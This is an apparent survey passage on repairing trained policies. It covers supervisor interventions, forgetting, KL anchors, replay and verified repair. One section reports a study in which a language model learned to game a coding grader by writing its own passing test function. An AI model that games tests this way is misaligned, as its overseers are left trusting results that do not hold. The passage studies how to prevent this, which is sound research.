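Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT on the lander and on simulated running and walking robots. Their supervisor was a policy trained on the true reward, and it intervened when the agent's action was worse than its own by more than a set amount. They compared RIFT with RLIF, which they treated as the same objective with $\omega$ set to zero. RIFT consistently did better, especially when the original policy was good and the supervisor intervened only after large mistakes.

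On the lander, they also made the supervisor less reliable:

| Supervisor | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts at once | 62% | 99% |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that deserve a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops about 90% of good runs | 67% | 91% |
| Wrongly stops about 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

Missed stops did little harm to RIFT, because they only weaken the average penalty. False stops are worse, since they also prevent the agent from observing the rest of the run. The difference in the last row is well within the variation between training runs.

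RIFT learned to land under a supervisor that objected to fast descents. Pronovost and colleagues then made the supervisor so strict that it would also have stopped the expert. RIFT still landed, by approaching more slowly than either the expert or the original policy, and it sometimes circled back for a second attempt. It did less well with supervisors that watched only the lander's horizontal motion. Some of those landers crashed, because the supervisors' rules did not cover crashes.

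Pronovost and colleagues also directly tested their theory that RIFT works by using task information already in the original policy. They trained an original policy only to avoid stops, so that it contained no other information about the task. It landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate, which supports the theory.

The experiments also depart from the theory in another way. Using the original policy's log-probabilities made training unstable, so Pronovost and colleagues replaced them with a narrow bell curve around the policy's usual action. The anchor then becomes a penalty on the squared distance from that action, which doesn't reflect how the original policy ranks the alternatives. If the original policy usually crosses the wet floor, the penalty is lowest for whichever permitted action is numerically closest to crossing, even if the original policy would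 hardly ever take it.

Nobody has yet tested RIFT with human supervisors. The lander's training took 2.5 million steps, and at ten steps a second, a person would have to watch for nearly 70 hours.

### Working out what the supervisor objects to

A supervisor who takes control and continues the task gives more information than one who only presses a button. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, use these takeovers to estimate the reward that the original policy is missing. They assume that the human's reward is the original policy's unknown reward plus a weighted sum of measurable features, such as the height at which a robot pushes a bottle. The method, MEReQ, estimates only the weights in this sum:

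1. Run the policy under supervision and record which steps the human controlled.
2. Add up each feature over the human's steps.
3. Run the current policy in a simulator to estimate the same totals for an equal number of steps.
4. Raise the weight of each feature that the human's behaviour has more of, and lower the weights of the others.
5. Update the policy by residual Q-learning with the new weights, then repeat from step 3 until the totals nearly match.
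6. Collect more supervised runs, and finish when the human intervenes rarely enough.

MEReQ can also count the early part of each uninterrupted stretch as acceptable behaviour, since the human saw it and didn't intervene. This made training more stable, although in a driving simulation it didn't reduce the number of human steps needed.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two preferences. A simulated car that changed lanes freely had to keep to the right-hand lane where possible, and a robot arm that pushed a wine bottle at any height had to push near the bottom so that the bottle wouldn't tip over. They counted the steps of human control needed before the human was in control for less than 5% of the time:

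| Method | Car, human supervisor | Real robot arm, human supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| MEReQ | 654 | 423 |
| Infer the whole reward, start from the original policy | 1,270 | 564 |
| Infer the whole reward, start from a random policy | 2,482 | 879 |

Inferring only the missing part roughly halved the human effort for the car and reduced it by a quarter for the arm. Each method had only three trials, so the smaller saving is uncertain. Simulated supervisors, with eight trials per method, gave similar savings of 48% and 21%.

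In the bottle simulation, where the true reward was known, MEReQ's policy scored −141 on average and the expert scored −116. A version of human-gated DAgger, which copies the human's corrections, scored −158, much closer to MEReQ than the methods that inferred the whole reward were. Copying corrections is therefore still a reasonable choice for someone who has no simulator.

MEReQ also depends on having the right features. If the delivery robot's features include delivery time and distance but not wet tiles, no choice of weights can express the supervisor's objection. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by designing features that matched the preferences they wanted to teach. When the features are right, MEReQ has an advantage over a policy that only imitates, because its weights form a short, readable statement of what the supervisor seems to want, which the supervisor can check before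 anyone deploys the robot.

### Learning the rule behind safe demonstrations

People can sometimes demonstrate a task safely without being able to state the rule they are following. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* tries to recover the rule from their demonstrations. It starts from a known reward and looks for places where the demonstrators could have earned more but didn't. If skilled operators always take a longer route around a patch of floor, the rule probably forbids crossing it.

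Many rules can explain the same demonstrations. The operators may have avoided the patch because it was wet, because people were standing there, or because of a rule about that part of the building. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, avoid having to choose one. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate how likely it is that a state came from the demonstrations. In familiar states, the agent learns from the ordinary reward. In unfamiliar ones, it receives a penalty, and training discourages it from valuing an action more highly than the demonstrated action in a comparable state. The agent can therefore still learn to return to familiar states.

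They tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks with 40 human demonstrations each. None of the demonstrations broke a constraint. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost:

| Task | Trained on reward alone | SafeQIL | Human demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
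| Push an object with a car | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by between 30% and 93%, but it never came close to matching the demonstrators, who committed no violations. Its reward was also negative in the two car tasks. An older method that infers the constraints explicitly did better on the circle task, with a cost of 5 and almost the same reward, but it earned much less reward in both car tasks. Papadopoulos and Vouros ran only three training seeds, and the cost of SafeQIL's button-pressing policy varied enormously between them.

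These agents learned from scratch. Applying the method to an existing policy would raise a further problem, because SafeQIL treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe. If the safe demonstrations covered only the delivery robot's route past the wet floor, the dry corridors it uses on other jobs would be unfamiliar, and training would penalise the robot for entering them.

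## Keeping existing skills while one behaviour changes

Training the delivery robot to go round the wet floor can also make it worse at its jobs on dry floors. Researchers call this loss of old skills *forgetting*. Most methods of preventing it keep the new policy close to the original, which is a problem when correcting a fault, because the original policy has that fault.

### How a repair spreads

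The same neural network weights produce the agent's actions in every state, so changing them for one state also changes what the agent does in others.

A network with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose the robot can go straight on or turn off at every junction, and that the natural logarithm of its odds of turning off is

$$z = w_1 + w_2 x,$$

where $x$ is 1 if the floor ahead is wet and 0 if it is dry. The original policy has $w_1 = -4.6$ and $w_2 = 0$. It therefore turns off 1% of the time at every junction, which is right when the floor is dry and wrong when it is wet.

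Now train the robot at the wet junction only, until it turns off there 99% of the time. This requires $z$ to rise by 9.2. Both weights affect $z$ equally when $x = 1$, so gradient descent raises each of them by 4.6:

| Policy | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Turns off at wet junction | Turns off at dry junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −4.6 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| Trained at the wet junction only | 0 | 4.6 | 99% | 50% |
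| Ideal repair | −4.6 | 9.2 | 99% | 1% |

The robot now takes a wrong turn at half of the dry junctions. If the training data had included some dry junctions, those wrong turns would have pushed $w_1$ back down. The damage therefore occurs only when old and new situations share weights and the training data leaves out the old ones. A real network has many more weights and can separate situations better than this one, but its makers rarely know how well.

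### Skills lost before the agent needs them

Reinforcement learning makes the problem of missing data worse, because the policy determines which states the agent visits. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this destroys skills. It divides a task into *close* states, which the agent meets early, and *far* states, which it reaches only after dealing with the close ones.

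In a *state coverage gap*, the original policy handles states reached later in a task (far states) but not those near the start (close states). For example, a robot arm may be able to pick up objects but not open the drawer it must open first to reach them. While it learns to open the drawer, it never practises picking anything up, and the updates for the drawer overwrite that skill.

In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the original policy is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that handles the whole task. Its small errors add up, so it rarely reaches the later part of the task. Fine-tuning then improves its performance on the early part and damages its performance on the later part.

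Wołczyk and colleagues tested the first case on a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object round a wall. The original policy could do only the last two. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, success on the last stage had fallen to zero, although the network still gave high probability to some of the right actions. When the experimenters also trained the arm to reproduce the original policy's actions in stored states, it completed all four stages in 80% of runs.

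Their example of the second case was the dungeon game NetHack. The original policy, cloned from a rule-based program, scored about 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, but fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the original policy raised the score to over 10,000.

These experiments measured only success on the new task, so old skills mattered only if the agent needed them for that task. An amendment must also preserve the robot's ability to do its other jobs. If training never includes those jobs, the robot has no chance to relearn any it forgets.

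Some learning methods train a second network, the *value network*, to predict the return from each action, and move the policy towards actions with high predicted returns. Replacing this network can also make a policy lose skill. In *Analyzing and Overcoming Degradation in Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Wexler, Sarafian and Kraus copied trained policies for simulated walking and running, discarded their value networks and trained new ones for 50,000 steps. When they resumed updating the policies, performance usually dropped sharply and took about 500,000 steps to recover.

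The new value networks were trained almost entirely on the policy's usual actions. For one running policy, the new network ranked the usual action only around the 52nd percentile of nearby actions by predicted value, compared with the 95th under the original. The policy therefore moved towards actions it had never tried. A company that buys a controller without its value network could have the same problem. Wexler and colleagues didn't see this drop with methods such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's recent runs.

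### Forgetting and distance from the original policy

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model will forget. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They used two training methods for each model. One was reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. The other was *supervised fine-tuning*, the usual name for behaviour cloning in language models. They then tested the models on unrelated skills, such as general knowledge and programming for the language model and opening drawers for the robot.

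The training was repeated with dozens of settings so that the comparison could be made fairly, between models that had learned the new task equally well. Among these, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept far more of their old skills.

To find out why, they built a small problem that they could train to completion many times. A network looked at a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so an image of a 4 could correctly get the answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and forgetting meant getting worse at that. This table shows how well a curve fitted to each measurement explained the forgetting, where an $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect fit:

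| Change between the original and new networks | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from original to new | 0.96 |
| KL divergence from new to original | 0.93 |
| Change in weights, scaled by their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activity | 0.52–0.55 |
| Total change in weights | 0.34 |

Shenfeld and colleagues measured both divergences on the *new* task, so a developer can calculate them without the old data, which makes the result useful. In the language models, the fit with the first measurement was weaker ($R^2 = 0.71$).

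A further test supports the idea that distance matters more than the training method. For the digit problem, Shenfeld and colleagues found the set of correct labels closest to the network's existing answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the way it reweights what the policy already does. Suppose a robot crosses a wet floor 90% of the time, goes round to the left 8% of the time and to the right 2% of the time. If we train it to match only the runs in which it avoided the wet floor, it will go left 80% of the time and right 20%. Of all the policies that never cross, this one has the smallest KL divergence from itself to the original, at 2.3. Training the robot to copy a human demonstrator who always goes right would give a divergence of 3.9. They prove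 that policy-gradient training with a yes-or-no reward ends at the fully successful policy closest to the original, under conditions that a neural network meets only approximately.

Applying this result to an amendment needs care, because these models were learning new tasks with many acceptable solutions, whereas the delivery robot has to abandon an action it takes 99% of the time. If it stops crossing completely, the KL divergence from the original to the new policy is infinite, whatever happens to its other skills. Even a partial repair needs a large divergence at the junction. The finding is more useful as a reason to choose the repair closest to the original policy among those that remove the fault equally well.

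### Learning from the policy's own attempts

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently found the same difference between the two kinds of training. They taught language models to follow detailed instructions, answer general-knowledge questions and solve arithmetic puzzles, then tested each model on the tasks it hadn't trained on. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers from a larger model. These are the percentage points gained on the new task and lost, on average, on the others:

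| Model and new task | Supervised: gained | Supervised: lost | GRPO: gained | GRPO: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

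Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to *on-policy* data, which the current policy has just produced. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO had little effect, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Replacing GRPO with a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group reduced the gains, but forgetting mostly stayed low.

Shenfeld and colleagues also concluded that on-policy data accounts for the reduced forgetting. On the chemistry questions, training on the model's own answers caused less forgetting than training on fixed answers, whether or not the method also used wrong answers as negative examples.

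The two groups disagree about how far KL divergence explains forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across all their small models, methods and tasks. Pooling the tasks probably lowers this figure, because supervised training produced divergences of roughly 800 to 1,250 on the arithmetic task and below 62 on the others. But even within a single task, higher divergence did not always come with more forgetting. When a small Llama model trained on knowledge questions with its own earlier answers, its divergence was 39 and it lost 34.6 points on other tasks. When it trained with the larger model's answers, its divergence was 48 and it lost 28.9 points.

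Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per question from the original model, kept the correct ones and trained the model on them. This caused a lot of forgetting, although in the theory of Shenfeld and colleagues it should cause little, because it produces the closest possible target to the original model. One likely reason is that the network learned the particular answers in this small sample instead of matching the whole distribution they came from. Drawing new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting to little or none, so the samples don't have to be new at every step.

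Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting when the new behaviour is too different from the old. Chen and colleagues showed this with a simple simulation that represented old and new behaviour as bell curves. Reinforcement learning preserved the old curve when the policy already had a separate curve near the new target, but forgetting began as the target moved further away. When the policy had a single curve for both behaviours, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than imitation did.

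On-policy data is of limited use for the delivery robot because only 1% of its own attempts are dry runs, which leaves little good behaviour to reinforce. Demonstrations supply the missing behaviour but are off-policy. DAgger is a compromise, since the expert chooses the actions for states the learner reaches. Another option would be to start with a few demonstrations, then have the robot generate new runs in each round and train on the dry ones. Neither group tested these combinations on a settled bad habit.

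### The KL anchor at the wet junction

An *anchor* is any term in the training objective that pulls the new policy towards the original. The most common one is a KL penalty with weight $a$:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - a\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\bigl[D\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\bigr].$$

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy for a single decision gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_0 e^{r/a}$, where $r$ is the action's reward. Let $c$ be the penalty for crossing the wet floor minus the 3 points that the short route saves. The delivery robot's odds of taking the short route instead of the long one are then

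$$99\,e^{-c/a}.$$

Without an anchor, any $c$ above zero would stop the crossings. With one, the result depends on the ratio of $c$ to $a$:

| $c/a$ | Crosses the wet floor | KL divergence from new to original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.14 |
| 4.6 | 50% | 1.61 |
| 6.8 | 10% | 3.82 |
| 9.2 | 1% | 4.50 |

The divergences are in *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. Reducing crossings to 1% requires a net penalty of 9.2 times the anchor weight. As in residual Q-learning, the original policy's preference acts as a reward, here worth $4.6a$ points per crossing. The anchor gives the same bonus for going straight on at a dry junction, where that is correct.

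The developer therefore has to trade one against the other. Suppose $c$ is 4.6, and errors in training make turning off at a dry junction look 2 points better than it really is. These are the results for three anchor weights:

| Anchor weight | Crosses the wet floor | Wrongly turns off at a dry junction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 3% |
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 36% |

The developer could keep the anchor at 1 and double $c$ instead. That would reduce the crossings to 1% without increasing the wrong turns if the training errors stayed the same size. But errors in predicted returns often grow with the size of the rewards, and a stronger push at the wet junction can change behaviour elsewhere through shared weights.

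*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports this trade-off in two language models trained with GRPO to stop giving harmful answers. Without a KL anchor, the models became much safer but lost general skills. Adding the anchor preserved those skills but made the safety training much less effective. Similarly, Gong and colleagues had found that a strong penalty for leaving a cloned policy preserved the demonstrators' mistakes in simulated robots.

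An anchor that averages over the states the current policy visits also doesn't protect the policy's behaviour in other states. Wołczyk and colleagues saw this in NetHack, which has a box-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon. Early in fine-tuning, the agent never got that far, so the anchor did little to preserve its skill at the puzzle.

### Setting a maximum distance

In corrective reinforcement learning, the developer chooses the maximum distance instead of the anchor weight. Nazari and colleagues maximise the student's return subject to

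$$D(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta,$$

and adjust the anchor weight during training with a primal-dual method.

One experiment used a small grid world with walls. The teacher had learned to walk around them, but the student could also jump over some of them for a small extra penalty. With no limit on divergence from the teacher, the student found a very different path, with an average divergence of 0.89 per step. When the limit was 0.3, it changed only part of the route, and the average divergence was 0.23.

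But a limit on the average can't distinguish one large correction from many small mistakes. Suppose a delivery involves 100 decisions, one of them at the wet junction. Reducing crossings there to 1% uses 4.5 nats, or 0.045 per decision. A limit of 0.045 would allow this correction. It would also allow the robot to keep crossing the wet floor and raise its error rate from 1% to 10% at 63 of the dry junctions.

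Nazari and colleagues reduce the penalty for large divergences with *percentile clipping*, which caps each step's divergence at a chosen percentile of the divergences along the run. Capping at the 99th percentile would let the delivery robot change its behaviour at one junction in 100 with little penalty. A cap at the 100th percentile has no effect.

In a test of this method, the teacher zigzagged towards a goal even though a straight path was available. With a cap at the 95th percentile, the student followed two of the teacher's detours and then went straight. At the 80th or 85th, it followed one detour, and at the 70th or 75th it went straight all the way. At the 90th, the student kept choosing its actions partly at random, so the method doesn't always settle on a single route.

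The cap also does not specify where the student may disagree. Training will increase disagreement wherever that gains the most reward, which may be at a different shortcut that nobody has noticed yet.

### Applying the anchor selectively

The developer can avoid this by deciding where the anchor applies. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did so for language models using the *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the user's request. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on programming problems with a loophole. The model could define its own test function, and the grader gave full marks if that function ran without an error, even if the program was wrong.

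During training, the system prompt described the model as an expert programmer. An ordinary KL anchor compared the new and original models under that prompt. The selective version compared them only under the default prompt, which contained no system message:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\text{training prompt}) + w\,D\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\bigr)\ \text{under the default prompt}.$$

Both anchors had a weight of 0.05. These are the averages over four test prompts:

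| Training | Correct solutions | Exploited the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO without an anchor | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with the ordinary anchor | 40.3% | 0% |
| GRPO with the selective anchor | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

The ordinary anchor stopped the cheating but also prevented most of the useful learning. With the selective anchor, the model kept the improvement and hardly ever cheated. Each method had only three training runs, and accuracy varied by several points between them, but the selective anchor did better under all four prompts.

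It is less clear why the selective anchor prevented cheating under the training prompt, where the anchor didn't apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the anchor made cheating less likely in general, so the model rarely discovered the loophole and training rarely rewarded cheating.

This experiment differs from an amendment because the original model never cheated. Anchoring a model to a good original can prevent a new fault, but if the original had cheated under the default prompt, the same anchor would have preserved the cheating.

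Another experiment in the paper comes closer to changing one behaviour while keeping the rest. Zhao and colleagues trained the same model to mention goblins under one system prompt. At first, it mentioned them in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under others. When they added the original model's own answers under the default prompt to the training data, the rates were 63% and 4%.

This technique is called *replay*. It works for any agent, with a loss such as

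$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\bigl[D\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is a stored set of states. Unlike an anchor on the states the agent currently visits, replay protects skills that training doesn't otherwise use. For the delivery robot, the developer can fill $\mathcal{B}$ with dry junctions and leave out the wet one. In the two-weight network, this holds $w_1$ at −4.6 and leaves $w_2$ free to rise, which gives the ideal repair.

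Replay was the best method in Wołczyk and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, where an anchor on visited states failed completely. REDIRECT mixes good demonstrations with its edits, and PREFINE uses an imitation term; both serve a similar purpose to replay.

A developer who has no old data can generate some by running the original policy on tasks it does well. Replaying stored runs during fine-tuning protects only the skills the developer thought to include, and it also preserves any unnoticed faults in those runs.

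### Protecting the weights

*Elastic weight consolidation* protects old skills without replaying data. It adds a penalty for changing the weights that matter most to them:

$$\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2.$$

Here $\theta_{0,i}$ is the original value of a weight, and $F_i$, the *Fisher information*, measures how much a small change in that weight affects the policy's action probabilities in the old states. The developer no longer needs the old data after calculating $F_i$.

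At the dry junctions, $w_2$ has no effect, so its Fisher information is zero and it can change freely. The penalty correctly falls only on $w_1$, but it is a poor estimate of the damage from large changes. Half of the penalty approximates the KL divergence when changes are small. Raising $w_1$ from −4.6 to 0 makes the robot take a wrong turn at half of the dry junctions, and the KL divergence from the original to the new policy is 0.64. The approximation gives 0.10. It is too low because the original policy gives one action such a high probability that a small change in the weight barely affects it, and the approximation extrapolates from that small effect.

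In Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments, weight consolidation did better than ordinary fine-tuning but consistently worse than the best methods that compared actions. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that KL divergence predicts forgetting much better than weight changes do.

*Low-rank adapters* limit the form of the change instead of its size. The developer freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

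$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 32 has 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Training the adapter therefore takes fewer resources, and removing it undoes the change.

An adapter can still change old behaviour while it is in use. The two-weight network is a matrix with one row, so any change to it has rank 1. Even a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, could make the robot take wrong turns at half of the dry junctions. Zhao and colleagues used rank-32 adapters in all the experiments described above, including the one in which cheating rose from 0% to 50%.

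Reinforcement learning also does not seem to protect skills by changing few weights. Earlier work had reported that it leaves most weights untouched, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that this was because storing the weights in a 16-bit format rounded many small updates to zero. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed equally well but the updates were no longer sparse. The updates also had full rank.

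### Removing the part of an update that causes harm

*Gradient projection* compares two gradients at each step. One, $g_f$, comes from the loss for the fault, and the other, $g_k$, from a loss on behaviour worth keeping. If their dot product is negative, a step that reduces one loss increases the other. The method then removes the conflicting part of the repair:

$$g_f \leftarrow g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_k}{\|g_k\|^2}\,g_k.$$

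In the two-weight network, $g_k$ affects only $w_1$. Projection removes the repair's change to $w_1$ and keeps its change to $w_2$. But if $g_k$ comes from a KL penalty, it is zero at the start of training because the new policy still matches the original. The first step can therefore do harm before there is any conflict to detect. Projection also relies on the old examples in the current batch, and it only prevents harm from small steps. In REDIRECT, projection alone made the results slightly worse.

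Niu and colleagues' method, *null-space constrained policy optimisation* (NSPO), removes the harmful directions before training starts. A layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. Let the columns of $K$ be the inputs that the layer receives while the original model does ordinary tasks. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then

$$(W + \Delta)K = WK,$$

so the layer's output on those tasks doesn't change. The method works as follows:

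1. Run the original model on a sample of ordinary tasks and record each layer's inputs, $K$.
2. Calculate $KK^{\top}$ and find its eigenvectors, which are the directions in which the inputs vary. An eigenvalue near zero means that ordinary tasks hardly use that direction.
3. Collect the directions with eigenvalues below a small threshold in a matrix $\hat U$.
4. During training, multiply each layer's gradient by $\hat U\hat U^{\top}$, which keeps only the part that lies in those unused directions.

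The delivery robot's input at every dry junction is $(1, 0)$, where the 1 is the constant input for $w_1$ and the 0 is the wet-floor sensor's reading. An update that preserves the output for this input can change only $w_2$, which again gives the ideal repair. If the sensor read 0.1 on a wet floor instead of 1, $w_2$ would have to rise by 92 instead of 9.2. Without a sensor, wet and dry junctions would give the same input, and no update could make the robot treat them differently.

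Niu and colleagues tested NSPO on two language models. They sampled 1,000 examples of general questions, mathematics and programming to find the protected directions, and trained only on safety data. The first two rows below show how often the models gave harmful answers on two safety tests, and the others show general skills:

| Test | Llama 8B before | Llama 8B after | Qwen 7B before | Qwen 7B after |
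|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful answers | 7.5% | 0.2% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful answers | 34.2% | 16.8% | 41.9% | 19.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.4% | 76.4% | 81.7% | 82.0% |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 96.2% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 94.3% |

NSPO's largest loss on any of the seven tests of general skill was 2.9 points, for Llama on following instructions. NSPO was also faster than GRPO with a KL anchor, taking 85 seconds per training step for Llama instead of 108, because it doesn't need to compare each answer with the original model's.

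The equation in Niu and colleagues' proof covers only the sampled inputs, and only if the ignored eigenvalues are exactly zero, so their claim that it shows the method preserves general capabilities is too broad. The method doesn't protect skills that use other directions. They also prove that a small enough projected step doesn't make the safety objective worse, but the projection may remove so much of the gradient that the objective hardly improves.

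Protecting more skills also makes the unwanted behaviour harder to correct. When Niu and colleagues increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, the models kept more of their general skills but became less safe. Including the unwanted behaviour in the sample would also make it harder to correct, because the method would protect it along with everything else.

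## Repairs that come with guarantees

So far, the evidence that a repair works has come from test runs. Some methods try to prove that the repair removes the fault, preserves the old successes, or both. Such a proof covers particular starting states, usually for a limited number of steps, and relies on a model of how the robot moves.

### What a proof can cover

Tests can miss a rare fault, as in the earlier example of one wet crossing in a thousand runs. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), a proof has to cover the policy and its environment together, because each action affects which states come next.

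A *verifier* does this by following a whole set of runs at once, a calculation called *reachability analysis*. Say the robot is driving towards a wet patch 10 metres away. It starts anywhere in the first metre and moves between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per step, so after eight steps it must be between 7.2 and 9.8 metres along. If it always turns off by then, no run from that starting region reaches the water. For a realistic robot, the exact set of reachable states is too complicated to compute, so the verifier encloses it in a simpler shape, such as a box. That shape usually includes some states the robot can't reach, so the verifier may reject a good policy, but it never passes a faulty one.

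A proof needs to cover both the old failures and the old successes. If it covers only the failures, the robot could go round the wet floor but take wrong turns everywhere else. A proof that covers only the successes would already hold for the original policy, so it wouldn't show that the repair had worked.

### Learning from a safety controller

Zhou and colleagues start with a safety controller that has a model of how the vehicle moves. At each step, the controller simulates the policy's next few actions. If it predicts danger, it checks whether the vehicle could still stay safe after taking the policy's proposed action, and replaces the action if not.

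Their first algorithm, *naive repair*, runs the policy and the controller together, trains the policy on all the recorded actions, and repeats until the controller no longer intervenes. This resembles human-gated DAgger with a program in place of the human supervisor, except that it also trains on the policy's own safe actions.

Naive repair can make the policy worse at its task, because the controller is designed only for safety. Zhou and colleagues prove an upper limit on this loss of performance that grows with the square of the number of steps. But they assume that each step's penalty is between 0 and 1, so the true loss can't grow faster than the number of steps, and the limit is uninformative when interventions are common.

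Their second algorithm, *minimally deviating repair*, makes new training examples that stay closer to the original policy:

1. Apply naive repair and keep the safe trajectories it produces.
2. Calculate small shifts in the states and actions of each trajectory. The shifts should reduce the squared difference between the repaired and original policies' actions, $\tfrac12\sum_t \lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi_0(s_t)\rVert^2$, while the model still predicts that every state is safe.
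3. Train the policy on the shifted trajectories.
4. Apply naive repair again in case the controller has started to intervene, and repeat until the difference stops shrinking.

Both algorithms were tested on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average but reached the top too fast. Naive repair corrected the speed and took 89.3 steps, while minimally deviating repair took 84.9.

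In a driving simulator, they put a patch of ice on a roundabout and required the car to return to its lane within five seconds of leaving it. The target speed was 8 metres per second:

| Policy | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 |
| Original, with ice | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Original and safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
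| Naive repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Minimally deviating repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 |

After the ice was removed, the naively repaired car still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of its lane. The other car stayed in its lane, so the smaller change to its policy had also preserved more of the old behaviour.

The repaired network is also fast enough to control the car, which needed a new action every 0.03 seconds. The network took 0.0003 seconds to choose an action, whereas the safety controller took 0.39 seconds to find a safe one.

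Neither algorithm proves that the repaired policy is safe. Zhou and colleagues say it is safe "with high probability" if the controller never intervenes in a batch of runs. They used batches of 20 runs for Mountain Car and 10 for the roundabout. If the controller still had to intervene in one run in ten on average, a batch of 20 would have no interventions 12% of the time, and a batch of 10 would have none 35% of the time.

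### Protecting the starting states that already work

Lu and colleagues use a verifier to check which old successes remain after a repair. One network controls their care robot everywhere, so there may be no set of weights that works for both the kitchen and the living room. They therefore prioritize keeping the old successes and repair only as many failures as that allows.

There are infinitely many starting states, so the algorithm, *incremental simulated annealing repair* (ISAR), divides them into small regions. It scores each run by its *robustness*, the margin by which the run meets the requirement. For example, if an underwater vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe, a run that ranges from 12 to 40 metres has a robustness of 2. A negative score means the run fails the requirement.

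ISAR then works as follows:

1. Run the verifier on every region, and simulate the policy from 100 random starting states in each.
2. Protect the regions that pass verification. List those with a simulated failure, starting with the ones closest to success.
3. Take the first region on the list and add random noise to the network's weights.
4. Keep the new weights if they raise the objective below, and sometimes even if they lower it, but only if every protected sample still succeeds. Repeat the noise and the check up to 100 times.
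5. Protect any newly repaired regions and move on to the next.
6. Run the verifier on every region again at the end.

The objective for a region with samples $\hat S_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{|\hat S_i|}\sum_{s\in\hat S_i}\rho(s) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|\hat S^{s}|}\sum_{s\in\hat S^{s}}\log\rho(s),$$

where $\rho$ is robustness and $\hat S^{s}$ contains the protected samples. The logarithm falls steeply as a protected run's margin approaches zero, which discourages changes that would nearly break it.

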